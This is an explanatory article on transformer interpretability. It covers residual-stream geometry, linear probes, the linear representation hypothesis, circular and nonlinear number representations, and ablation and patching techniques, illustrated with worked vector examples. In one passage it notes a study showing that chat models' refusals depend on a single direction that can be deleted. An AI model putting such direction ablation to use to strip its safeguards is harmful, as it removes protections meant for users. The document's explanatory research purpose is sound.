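# Linear and Nonlinear Representations of Numbers and Concepts in Transformers, and What Ablation Shows

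## The residual stream and how information is read from it

Large language models are neural networks that continue text, and nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. A transformer turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers. Any information the model extracts from the text, such as that 37 is odd or that Tuesday follows Monday, has to be encoded in those lists. Interpretability research tries to explain what networks compute, including how the lists encode this information. Many researchers expect a concept to have its own straight direction in the space of possible lists, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Others have found circles for the days of the week and a helix for numbers. To learn whether a model depends on such a structure, researchers delete it while the model runs and check how the answers change.

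A little vector geometry is enough to describe both the shapes of representations and the deletions made in ablation. We can introduce most of it with the sum "37 + 25 =".

### From tokens to scores

A transformer first splits its prompt into tokens, which are the words, word pieces and numerals in its fixed vocabulary. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 361. GPT-J therefore receives the prompt "37+25=" as the four tokens 37, +, 25 and =. A lookup table then maps each token to a vector, which in GPT-J is a list of 4,096 numbers.

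This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. GPT-J has 28 layers. In each one, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the prompt, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. The stream then takes the value

h_new = h_old + attention + MLP

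and the next layer starts from there. At the end, the vector above "=" is a plain sum of 57 vectors: the one from the lookup table, 28 attention outputs and 28 MLP outputs. The value of the stream at one layer and one token, for one input, is an activation.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Layers use it to pass information to one another, and it does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, so an activation can still hold information long after the last layer that used it.

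At first, the vector at the "=" position contains no information about 37 or 25. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J produces the answer there by swapping internal vectors between runs on different sums. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, carry the two numbers to the "=" position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 add the numbers, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use the result to raise the score of the token 62. The tracing covers only the sums that GPT-J gets right, which are 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B, a later model of similar size, gets 98.0% right.

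The last step is a linear map, the unembedding, which holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product u · h, found by multiplying the matching entries of u and the final vector h and adding the results. The model gives the highest probability to the token with the highest score. For that token to be 62, h must have a larger dot product with the vector for 62 than with the vectors for 61, 72 and every other token.

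### Linear reading, nonlinear computing

Attention steps and MLPs read the stream linearly, much as the unembedding does. Each multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, so each number it receives is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Individual coordinates therefore have no special status in principle. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In practice, training leaves a few coordinates with unusual statistics, but researchers mostly look for directions and ignore individual coordinates.

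A model that reads linearly can still use arrangements other than straight lines, such as circles, because its MLPs apply a nonlinear function to what they read before writing anything back. Suppose an activation holds two angles, a and b, each as a point on a circle with coordinates cos and sin. A linear map can read any of those four numbers, or a weighted sum of them. But adding the angles requires cos(a + b), which equals cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, and a linear map cannot compute those products. The MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B can produce such products because they take two linear readings, apply a nonlinear function to one, and multiply the two. GPT-J's simpler MLPs have no multiplication step, but they could get these products from a function that roughly squares its input, since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy.

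### What normalisation removes

Each layer rescales the residual stream vector before reading it. Recent models commonly use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division sets the vector's length to √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so the length is always 64 for a width of 4,096. The vectors (3, 1, 2) and (6, 2, 4) therefore give the layer the same input. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the entries first.

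Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, measured the effect by running a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models. In GPT-J, activations had an average length of 111 before normalisation, with a standard deviation of 30. Afterwards the average was 49 and the standard deviation 1.3. The longest vector in the sample had a length of 4,758 before normalisation, and no vector was longer than 71 afterwards. The layer therefore loses nearly all the information in the length. It also changes the direction somewhat, because the learned gain stretches some coordinates more than others. In Llama 3 8B this turns vectors by about 20 degrees before attention and 25 before the MLP. The gain is the same for every input, though, so one can treat it as part of the layer's reading weights.

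Each layer reads a rescaled copy of the stream, while the stream keeps its full length. The vector tends to grow as layers add to it, and the share of any one contribution shrinks. Researchers at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, call this dilution. They replaced the plain sum with a weighted selection among earlier layers' outputs, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes several parallel streams that learned matrices mix at every layer. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such models, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026). GPT-J and the Llama 3 models use the plain sum.

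### One projection in full

A direction is a unit vector, a vector of length 1, and its use is to give every activation a single coordinate along it. Take a stream with only three dimensions, the activation h = (3, 1, 2) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The length of v is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, as it should be. The coordinate of h along v is the dot product:

h · v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6

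Multiplying v by this coordinate gives the component of h along v:

2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0)

Subtracting the component from h leaves the remainder:

(3, 1, 2) − (1.56, 2.08, 0) = (1.44, −1.08, 2)

The remainder's coordinate along v is zero, since 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0, so anything that reads the stream only along v now reads zero. This subtraction is the basic operation researchers use to delete a direction.

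Normalisation amplifies what remains after the subtraction. The original h has length √14, about 3.74, and the remainder has length √7.24, about 2.69. If a layer rescales both to the same length, the third coordinate, which the subtraction didn't change, comes out 39% larger in the remainder than in h. The effect is usually slight with thousands of dimensions rather than three, because one direction then holds a much smaller share of the length.

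Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It measures how closely they point the same way, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. For h and v it is 2.6 / 3.74, or 0.69, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 0.016 in magnitude, so even a cosine of 0.3 is far from chance in a real model.

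A subspace, such as a plane, is the set of all combinations of a few directions. Researchers use one when a single coordinate cannot hold the information they are looking for. For example, v and (0, 0, 1) span a plane. Because these directions are perpendicular, the part of h in the plane is the sum of its components along each, (1.56, 2.08, 2). The remainder is (1.44, −1.08, 0).

### Finding a direction to look along

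In a real model, researchers don't know v in advance. They usually look for it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates fitted to predict a property of the input. To test for "greater than 50", for example, they collect activations for many numbers, label them, and fit weights w so that w · h is high for numbers above 50 and low for the others. Accuracy on new examples then measures how well a linear reading can recover the property. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to compare the layers of a network. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses, an activation can contain information that isn't linearly decodable. Nonlinear probes have recovered grammatical structure more accurately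 than comparable linear ones.

The difference of class means is a simpler method, which averages the activations in each of two classes and subtracts one average from the other. It shows which way activations move when the property changes. This direction often differs from the probe's. Suppose the first coordinate holds the concept, +1 or −1, plus some noise, and the second coordinate holds the same noise alone. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so their difference points along (1, 0). The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, and half of the probe's weighting is on a coordinate that holds only noise.

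The gap is wider in real activations. For 150 probes on two models, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that the median cosine between the probe's weights and the direction in which the classes differed was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The difference of means had a cosine of 0.99 with that direction. Changing the training questions noticeably shifted the probe's weights but barely moved the difference of means.

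The difference of means can be a poor classifier, however. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the classes overlap if activations within each class also vary widely along that direction. The probe seems better for reading a property, and the difference of means for changing one. Marks and Tegmark's results in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) fit this pattern. Their probes built from class means classified true and false statements about as accurately as ordinary probes, and the directions from those probes influenced the model's outputs more.

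Principal component analysis finds, without labels, the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. Researchers use it to plot activations with thousands of dimensions in two, and they first found many of this field's circles and curves in such plots. But the directions with the most variation don't necessarily have the most influence on the model's output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined eighteen models and found that the direction of the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variation, so a plot of the top components can miss the direction that determines the next token.

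### Readable is not the same as used

All these tools describe activations without showing whether the model uses the information in them. A successful probe, for example, shows only that the information can be read from an activation. Because the residual stream keeps whatever the layers add, the probe may be picking up what the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on philosophical accounts under which an internal pattern counts as a representation of something only if it plays a causal part in the model's behaviour. On those accounts, leftover information that the model doesn't use is not a representation.

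Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. A probe could still tell past from present in the networks' sentence vectors with up to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and networks trained on mixed tenses did no better. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, because accuracy fell to between 60 and 63% when the researchers started from random ones. The networks were of a type older than the transformer, and the probe was a small nonlinear one, but neither detail changes the lesson that a probe can find information a network doesn't need for its task.

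In BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed that information from the final representation. Word prediction accuracy stayed at 94% when the word itself was visible in the input, and fell by less than one percentage point in a harder test where the word was hidden. Across the six grammatical properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the removal worsened the model's predictions.

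A single probe can also pick up both information the model uses and information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma 2 9B, splitting the activations into thousands of smaller components. Deleting components that the probe weighted heavily, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random components. Deleting components that ranked high on both probe weight and sensitivity flipped up to 27%, but the researchers had chosen these partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% is more informative, because someone reading the probe's weights would have taken those components for the model's representation of truth.

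A model can also use information that is hard to decode linearly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing some middle-layer activations changed the model's count, even though a linear probe could barely read the count there. In the last layers, the probe read the count easily, but replacing activations had almost no effect.

The gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model does is perhaps widest for numbers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with seven to eight billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models answered correctly 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Linear probes on the same models' activations picked the larger number 93 to 99% of the time. Two of the models almost always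 named whichever number came second, even though a probe could read the right answer from their activations. Training the models both to answer and to support the probe improved their answers on average, which hints at a link between what the probe reads and what the model answers. But Yuchi and colleagues never altered the encoded comparison while a model was answering to see whether the answer changed, so their results don't show whether any later layer uses it.

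## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, psychologists used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 1976 for the idea that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. The phrase then nearly disappeared until 2022, but in 2025 alone it appeared in 447 new papers. Those papers use it for several different claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

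### From word vectors to features

The modern idea began with arithmetic on words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They looked at the vector x that such a network had learned for each word, and found that pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, x_apple − x_apples was close to x_car − x_cars. To complete "see is to saw as return is to …", they computed

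x_saw − x_see + x_return

and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. With their largest vectors, this answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions correctly, while guessing gets a small fraction of one percent. That is a striking result for a network that nobody had taught grammar, but the arithmetic still failed more often than it worked. It did much better on verbs (62%) than on adjectives (24%). The choice of test matters too. A later set of word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

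Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this pattern into a general claim about neural networks. They call the properties that a network represents features, and admit that a satisfactory definition of the word is hard to find. Each feature has its own direction W, and an activation is a weighted sum of these directions:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The weight x₁ measures how strongly the first feature is present, and most weights are zero for any one input. The sum can contain more features than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. This works because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and because features that are rarely active together rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to tend to use linear codes because a layer reads the stream linearly and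 can pick out a feature with its own direction in one step, while a nonlinear code would take several layers to unpack.

On this account, only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The features themselves can be very complicated functions of the input. Parity, for example, is far from a linear function of a number's value. A linear probe that receives only the value can only set a threshold, and the best threshold classifies 51 of the numbers from 0 to 99 correctly as odd or even. But a model that has computed parity, by whatever means, can represent it linearly by storing +1 for even and −1 for odd along a single direction.

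### Four claims under one name

The oldest claim is that changing a concept shifts the activation by the same vector in every context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure this as the cosine similarity between the shifts in two contexts. Suppose that going from male to female moves an activation by (2, 1) for royalty and by (2, −1) for everyone else. The cosine is then (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6, because part of each shift depends on the combination of gender and rank. Identical shifts would give 1. Trained networks seldom reach 1, and an image network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of simple shapes levelled off well below it. A probe fitted in one context tends to make more mistakes in the other as the cosine falls.

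A weaker claim is that a linear probe can read the concept. In the example above, if each context is centred on zero, a probe that reads only the first coordinate separates male from female perfectly in both contexts, even though the two offsets are 53 degrees apart. A probe can also read a property that has no direction of its own. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work by Gould and colleagues that found features responding to all numbers with the same last digit. If a model has ten of these, one per digit, a probe can read parity by adding the coordinates for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, even if the model never treats odd numbers as a group.

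Many researchers care more about control, the claim that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Each steering vector was the mean difference between paired activations with and without the behaviour. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied in strength between prompts and was unreliable for many behaviours. It was more reliable where the paired differences pointed in similar directions, so the offset claim and the control claim seem, to some degree, to hold for the same behaviours.

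The sum in *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the whole activation, so it claims more than any statement about one concept. It also covers features that have no opposite. Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned set. Strengthening that feature made the model write more about the bridge. It is hard even to state the offset claim for this feature, because there is no natural pair of words that differ only in whether they refer to the bridge.

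### Why a probe is not an offset

An offset and a probe for the same stream are both lists of, say, 4,096 numbers. Researchers often compare them by cosine similarity, or add a probe's weights to the stream as if they were an offset. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that offsets and probes are different kinds of object, because they change differently when the coordinates change. If every activation h becomes Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, then an offset v becomes Av. For the probe to keep giving the same readings, its weights w must become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A.

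Two dimensions are enough to see this. Let the second coordinate of an activation hold parity. The offset v = (0, 1) changes the parity coordinate, and the probe w = (0, 1) reads it, so the two are identical as lists of numbers. For the activation h = (3, 2), the probe reads 2. Now let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that the new first coordinate is the sum of the two old ones. Then A⁻ᵀ has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and

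- the activation becomes Ah = (5, 2),
- the offset becomes Av = (1, 1),
- the probe becomes A⁻ᵀw = (0, 1).

The probe still reads 2. It would read 7 if it had changed to (1, 1), as the offset did. The offset's first entry changed because raising the old second coordinate now raises both new coordinates, but the new second coordinate alone is still enough to recover the old one.

The cosine between the offset and the probe has fallen from 1 to 0.71, although the concept has not changed. A probe and a difference of means can therefore have a low cosine even when they pick up the same concept. A rotation would preserve the angle, because A⁻ᵀ equals A for a rotation. Comparing the two directions by angle assumes that the model's own coordinates, up to rotation and overall scale, are the right ones for measuring angles.

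Yao and colleagues find a related shift in a well-known study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues added a difference-of-means vector to the activations and, in a separate intervention, deleted its direction from them. The vector's length affects only the addition. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that they test slightly different claims.

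### What the causal inner product unifies

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how offsets, probes and steering vectors could be connected. They distinguish three versions of the hypothesis:

- **Subspace:** all pairs that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, differ along one common line.
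- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read how probable each value of the concept is.
- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Their argument starts from the score u · h that the unembedding gives each word. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

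If the difference between the two words' vectors is parallel to u_woman − u_man, and the same holds for every other such pair, then all these pairs share one direction g. The dot product h · g then measures female against male for every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. The offset between output words can therefore be used as a probe for activations, which is how the subspace version of the hypothesis leads to the measurement version.

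A steering vector s must have a positive dot product with g, so that adding s makes "queen" more likely relative to "king". It must also have a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary freely alongside gender. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Language is one, since English and French each have a male and a female word for a monarch ("king" and "queen", "roi" and "reine"). Adding s therefore doesn't change the odds of "roi" against "king".

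To get from g to s, Park and colleagues change the inner product, the rule for calculating lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product has no special claim here, because one could transform all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix, transform the final activations to compensate, and get the same probabilities. They choose a rule under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and call it the causal inner product. Under this rule the probe and the steering vector become a single object, and one matrix converts between them:

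s = Cov(u)⁻¹ g

Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. The formula depends on the assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Even under this assumption, a family of inner products qualifies, and Park and colleagues used the simplest one.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including plurals, verb forms, capital cities and translations. For 26 of them, word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction also distinguished French Wikipedia text from Spanish, but the male-to-female direction did not. For the prompt "Long live the", adding the male-to-female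 steering vector made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". It raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" relative to "king", which differ only in capitalization.

The steering results are good evidence for a working direction, but the perpendicular angles are weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) found such angles practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Random vectors in high dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and multiplying by Cov(u)⁻¹ can bring them even closer to perpendicular.

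The theory also covers only some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that the theory needs pairs of single tokens, and that no such pair represents truthfulness. A pair can also differ in several concepts at once. This is a problem for odd versus even, since 36 and 37 differ in size and last digit as well as parity.

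The most serious limit for work on numbers is that the proofs cover only the last layer. They rely on the formula that turns the final activation into word probabilities, which doesn't apply to earlier layers. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) gives the other main proof, which has the same restriction. It shows that training to predict the next token and gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions together promote linear representations. But experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

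### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

A representation may be called nonlinear because it needs more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues use the word this way in their title. They found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which needs two dimensions, and later experiments on the model's answers suggest that it uses the circle. They accept that such a feature is linear in a broader sense, because it lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but they reject the claim that every feature is a line. They keep the idea that activations are sparse sums, but allow each term to be a point in a small subspace.

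The word can also describe a curve inside a flat subspace. Suppose a model stored the number n as the two coordinates n and n²/100. The numbers would lie on a parabola, and a linear probe could still read n exactly from the first coordinate. But moving an activation in a straight line from one number to another would take it off the parabola. The midpoint between 10, at (10, 1), and 90, at (90, 81), is (50, 41), but the number 50 is at (50, 25). A feature can also need two dimensions without being curved, for example if its values fill a flat disc.

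In the strictest sense, a representation is nonlinear if no linear probe can read it. The weekday circle doesn't meet this definition, since a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six. One property that can meet it is the parity of a sum. Suppose an activation holds the parities of two numbers as p and q, each +1 for even and −1 for odd. The sum of the numbers is even when p and q have the same sign, so a probe ap + bq + c would have to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Adding the first two conditions gives c > 0 and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no such probe exists. However, an MLP could compute the product pq, which is positive when the sum is even and negative when it is odd, and write it along a new direction, so a property that no linear probe can read at one layer may be easy to read at the next.

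### When a feature needs two dimensions

Any two features plotted together fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a feature is really two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions. The feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). It is a mixture if it combines distributions that don't overlap, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the feature. A feature that is neither is irreducible.

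Latitude and longitude are an example of a separable feature. If knowing how far north a place is tells you nothing about how far east it is, the two-dimensional feature is just two one-dimensional features. Real places fit this only roughly. For example, nearly every town south of 50 degrees south is in or near South America, so knowing that a town is that far south narrows down its longitude.

Dog breeds are an example of a mixture. If each breed has its own direction, a poodle has a nonzero coordinate on the poodle direction and zero on all the others. The breeds are not independent, since being a poodle rules out being a beagle, but the feature still splits into parts that never occur together. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2025) describes categories like this as polytopes, which generalize polygons to higher dimensions.

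A circle passes both tests for irreducibility. Its coordinates are cos θ and sin θ, which aren't independent, because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, because a rotated circle is the same circle. The circle isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, so no sizeable part of it fits into one dimension.

Seven separate weekdays are a less clear-cut case than a continuous circle, and real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues also use two graded scores. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The second is the largest share of inputs for which some coordinate is close to zero while the feature is active. On both scores, the weekday cluster in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, looked more irreducible than typical clusters.

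A whole number n has the position (cos πn, sin πn) on a circle of period 2. The sine is always 0 and the cosine is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so parity needs only one dimension. Longer periods need a plane, which matters for the helical representation of numbers that researchers have found.

### The Othello board

Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on how researchers describe the feature. The best-known case is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from its activations, while linear probes did poorly, so the representation appeared to be clearly nonlinear.

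Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Instead of asking whether each square was black, white or empty, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move, belonged to the opponent, or was empty. The results on the same network were very different:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy across layers |
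|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

Always choosing the most common state of each square at each turn gives 61.8%, so the linear probes for colour had learned little.

The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on the combination of its owner and the parity of the turn. Black discs are "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns. This is the same structure as the parity of a sum, and a linear probe cannot read the colour from the owner and the turn's parity.

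Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses the directions they found. They added a direction to change a disc's owner, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. The earlier method, which adjusted activations step by step using a nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 errors. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that later work found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head.

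The result supports the hypothesis but also makes it harder to test. A linear probe may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong labels, and they can always try others.

### Strong and weak forms

In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some of them that way. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and the weekday circle is one if "direction" means a line. Supporters can keep the strong form by broadening "direction" to include planes and other small subspaces.

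That repair doesn't cover a code that Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks stored the token at each position by magnitude instead of direction, in layers like those of an onion. Any direction cuts across several layers, so no separate subspace holds one position. A decimal such as 0.374 works in a similar way: it packs three digits into one number at three different scales, and the middle digit is not a linear function of that number.

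The example is limited because these were tiny recurrent networks trained on an artificial task. Larger ones stored each position in its own linear subspace, although Csordás and colleagues found that this was also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. The example still shows that training can produce such codes. Most causal experiments intervene only on linear representations, so they could easily miss a similar code in a language model.

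*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* objects that no counterexample can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some". Supporting examples don't establish a general result either, since a finding about gender in one model is little evidence about parity in another. The survey recommends specifying the model, layer, feature and dataset before making a claim, and stating whether the claim is about reading the feature or about the model's use of it.

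A testable claim about parity might be that a linear probe can tell odd from even numbers in GPT-J with 99% accuracy on numbers it wasn't fitted on. The probe would read the activation at the number's token after layer 10, for whole numbers from 0 to 360 in a fixed prompt. A claim that the model uses the parity direction would also have to name an intervention, such as reversing the coordinate along that direction, and predict the result, such as the answer changing from "odd" to "even". Neither result would tell us what happens at layer 20, with number words instead of numerals, or in a conversation that shifts the direction.

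A model can represent some relations linearly but not others. Merullo and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, found that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B a linear map could take a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive. Relations tended to be linear when their two members often appeared together in the training data. Whether that frequency causes the linear structure is still an open question.

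## How a direction is ablated and what it is compared with

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by replacing an activation h with an altered version h′ while the model runs, so that later layers compute from h′. Ablation removes the component of h along the direction, steering increases it, and patching replaces it with the component from another input. The formulas are similar, but small differences between them change how a result should be interpreted.

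### Deleting a coordinate

The simplest ablation is the subtraction that turned (3, 1, 2) into (1.44, −1.08, 2) earlier:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Zero ablation of a direction v sets the coordinate along v to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. But zero may be far from the values that coordinate normally takes. Suppose negative film reviews sit at 8 along v and positive ones at 10. A later layer might distinguish them by subtracting 9, which gives −1 for a negative review and +1 for a positive one. After the ablation it gets −9 for both, which is nine times the normal value for a negative review. If the model then misclassifies positive reviews, we can't tell whether the ablation removed information it needed or added a false signal that the reviews were negative.

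Projecting to the mean avoids this problem:

h′ = h − ((h − m) · v)v

Here m is the mean activation over a reference set of inputs. If half the reviews in the set are positive, the mean coordinate is 9. Ablation then removes only the difference between the classes, because it moves both to 9 and the later layer gets 0. The choice of reference set matters because if nine reviews in ten were positive, the mean would be 9.8, and the later layer would treat every review as positive.

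Researchers face the same choice when they ablate whole components of a model. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that setting an attention head's output to zero creates an activation that never occurred in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and lists alternatives. Resample ablation uses the value from another input, so each review in the example would get an 8 or a 10. Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model least. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) shows that no other way of cutting a component off from the input does less damage, so the remaining damage is less likely to come from a badly chosen value.

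To delete several directions at once, researchers use subspace ablation:

h′ = h − VVᵀ(h − m)

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Vᵀ(h − m) gives the coordinates of h in the subspace relative to the mean, and multiplying by V turns them back into a vector to subtract. If the columns weren't perpendicular, the formula could subtract their shared component twice.

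Unlike ablation, subtracting a fixed vector, h′ = h − d, shifts every activation by the same amount and removes no information. With d = 2v, the reviews move from 8 and 10 along v to 6 and 8. They are still 2 apart, so a probe with a threshold of 7 separates them as well as before. The model's answers may still change, because its later layers use the old threshold of 9. Subtracting a vector that depends on the input's label, as in one experiment on parity, can by contrast change the distance between classes.

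### Adding and swapping

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the push. Activation patching in its full form replaces the activation h_o from the original input with h_c, the activation from another input. To patch only the coordinate along v, researchers use

h′ = h_o + ((h_c − h_o) · v)v

The interventions move the two kinds of review to different places along v:

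| Intervention | Negative reviews, at 8 | Positive reviews, at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Projection to the mean | 9 | 9 |
| Subtracting 2v | 6 | 8 |
| Steering by +2v | 10 | 12 |
| Patching from a review of the other kind | 10 | 8 |

Patching keeps the coordinate at values that the model produces on ordinary inputs. The activation as a whole may still be unlike any the model ordinarily produces, since the rest of the vector comes from a review of the opposite kind.

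### Learning what to swap

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns which subspace to patch. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method, which uses the swap

h′ = h_o + RRᵀ(h_c − h_o)

The columns of R are again perpendicular unit vectors. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, with named variables. For each pair of inputs, they use the algorithm to compute what the answer to the first input would be if one variable took its value from the second. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the model's weights fixed, so that swapping in the second input's activation along the columns of R produces that answer as often as possible. The score is the share of new pairs on which the swap gives the algorithm's answer.

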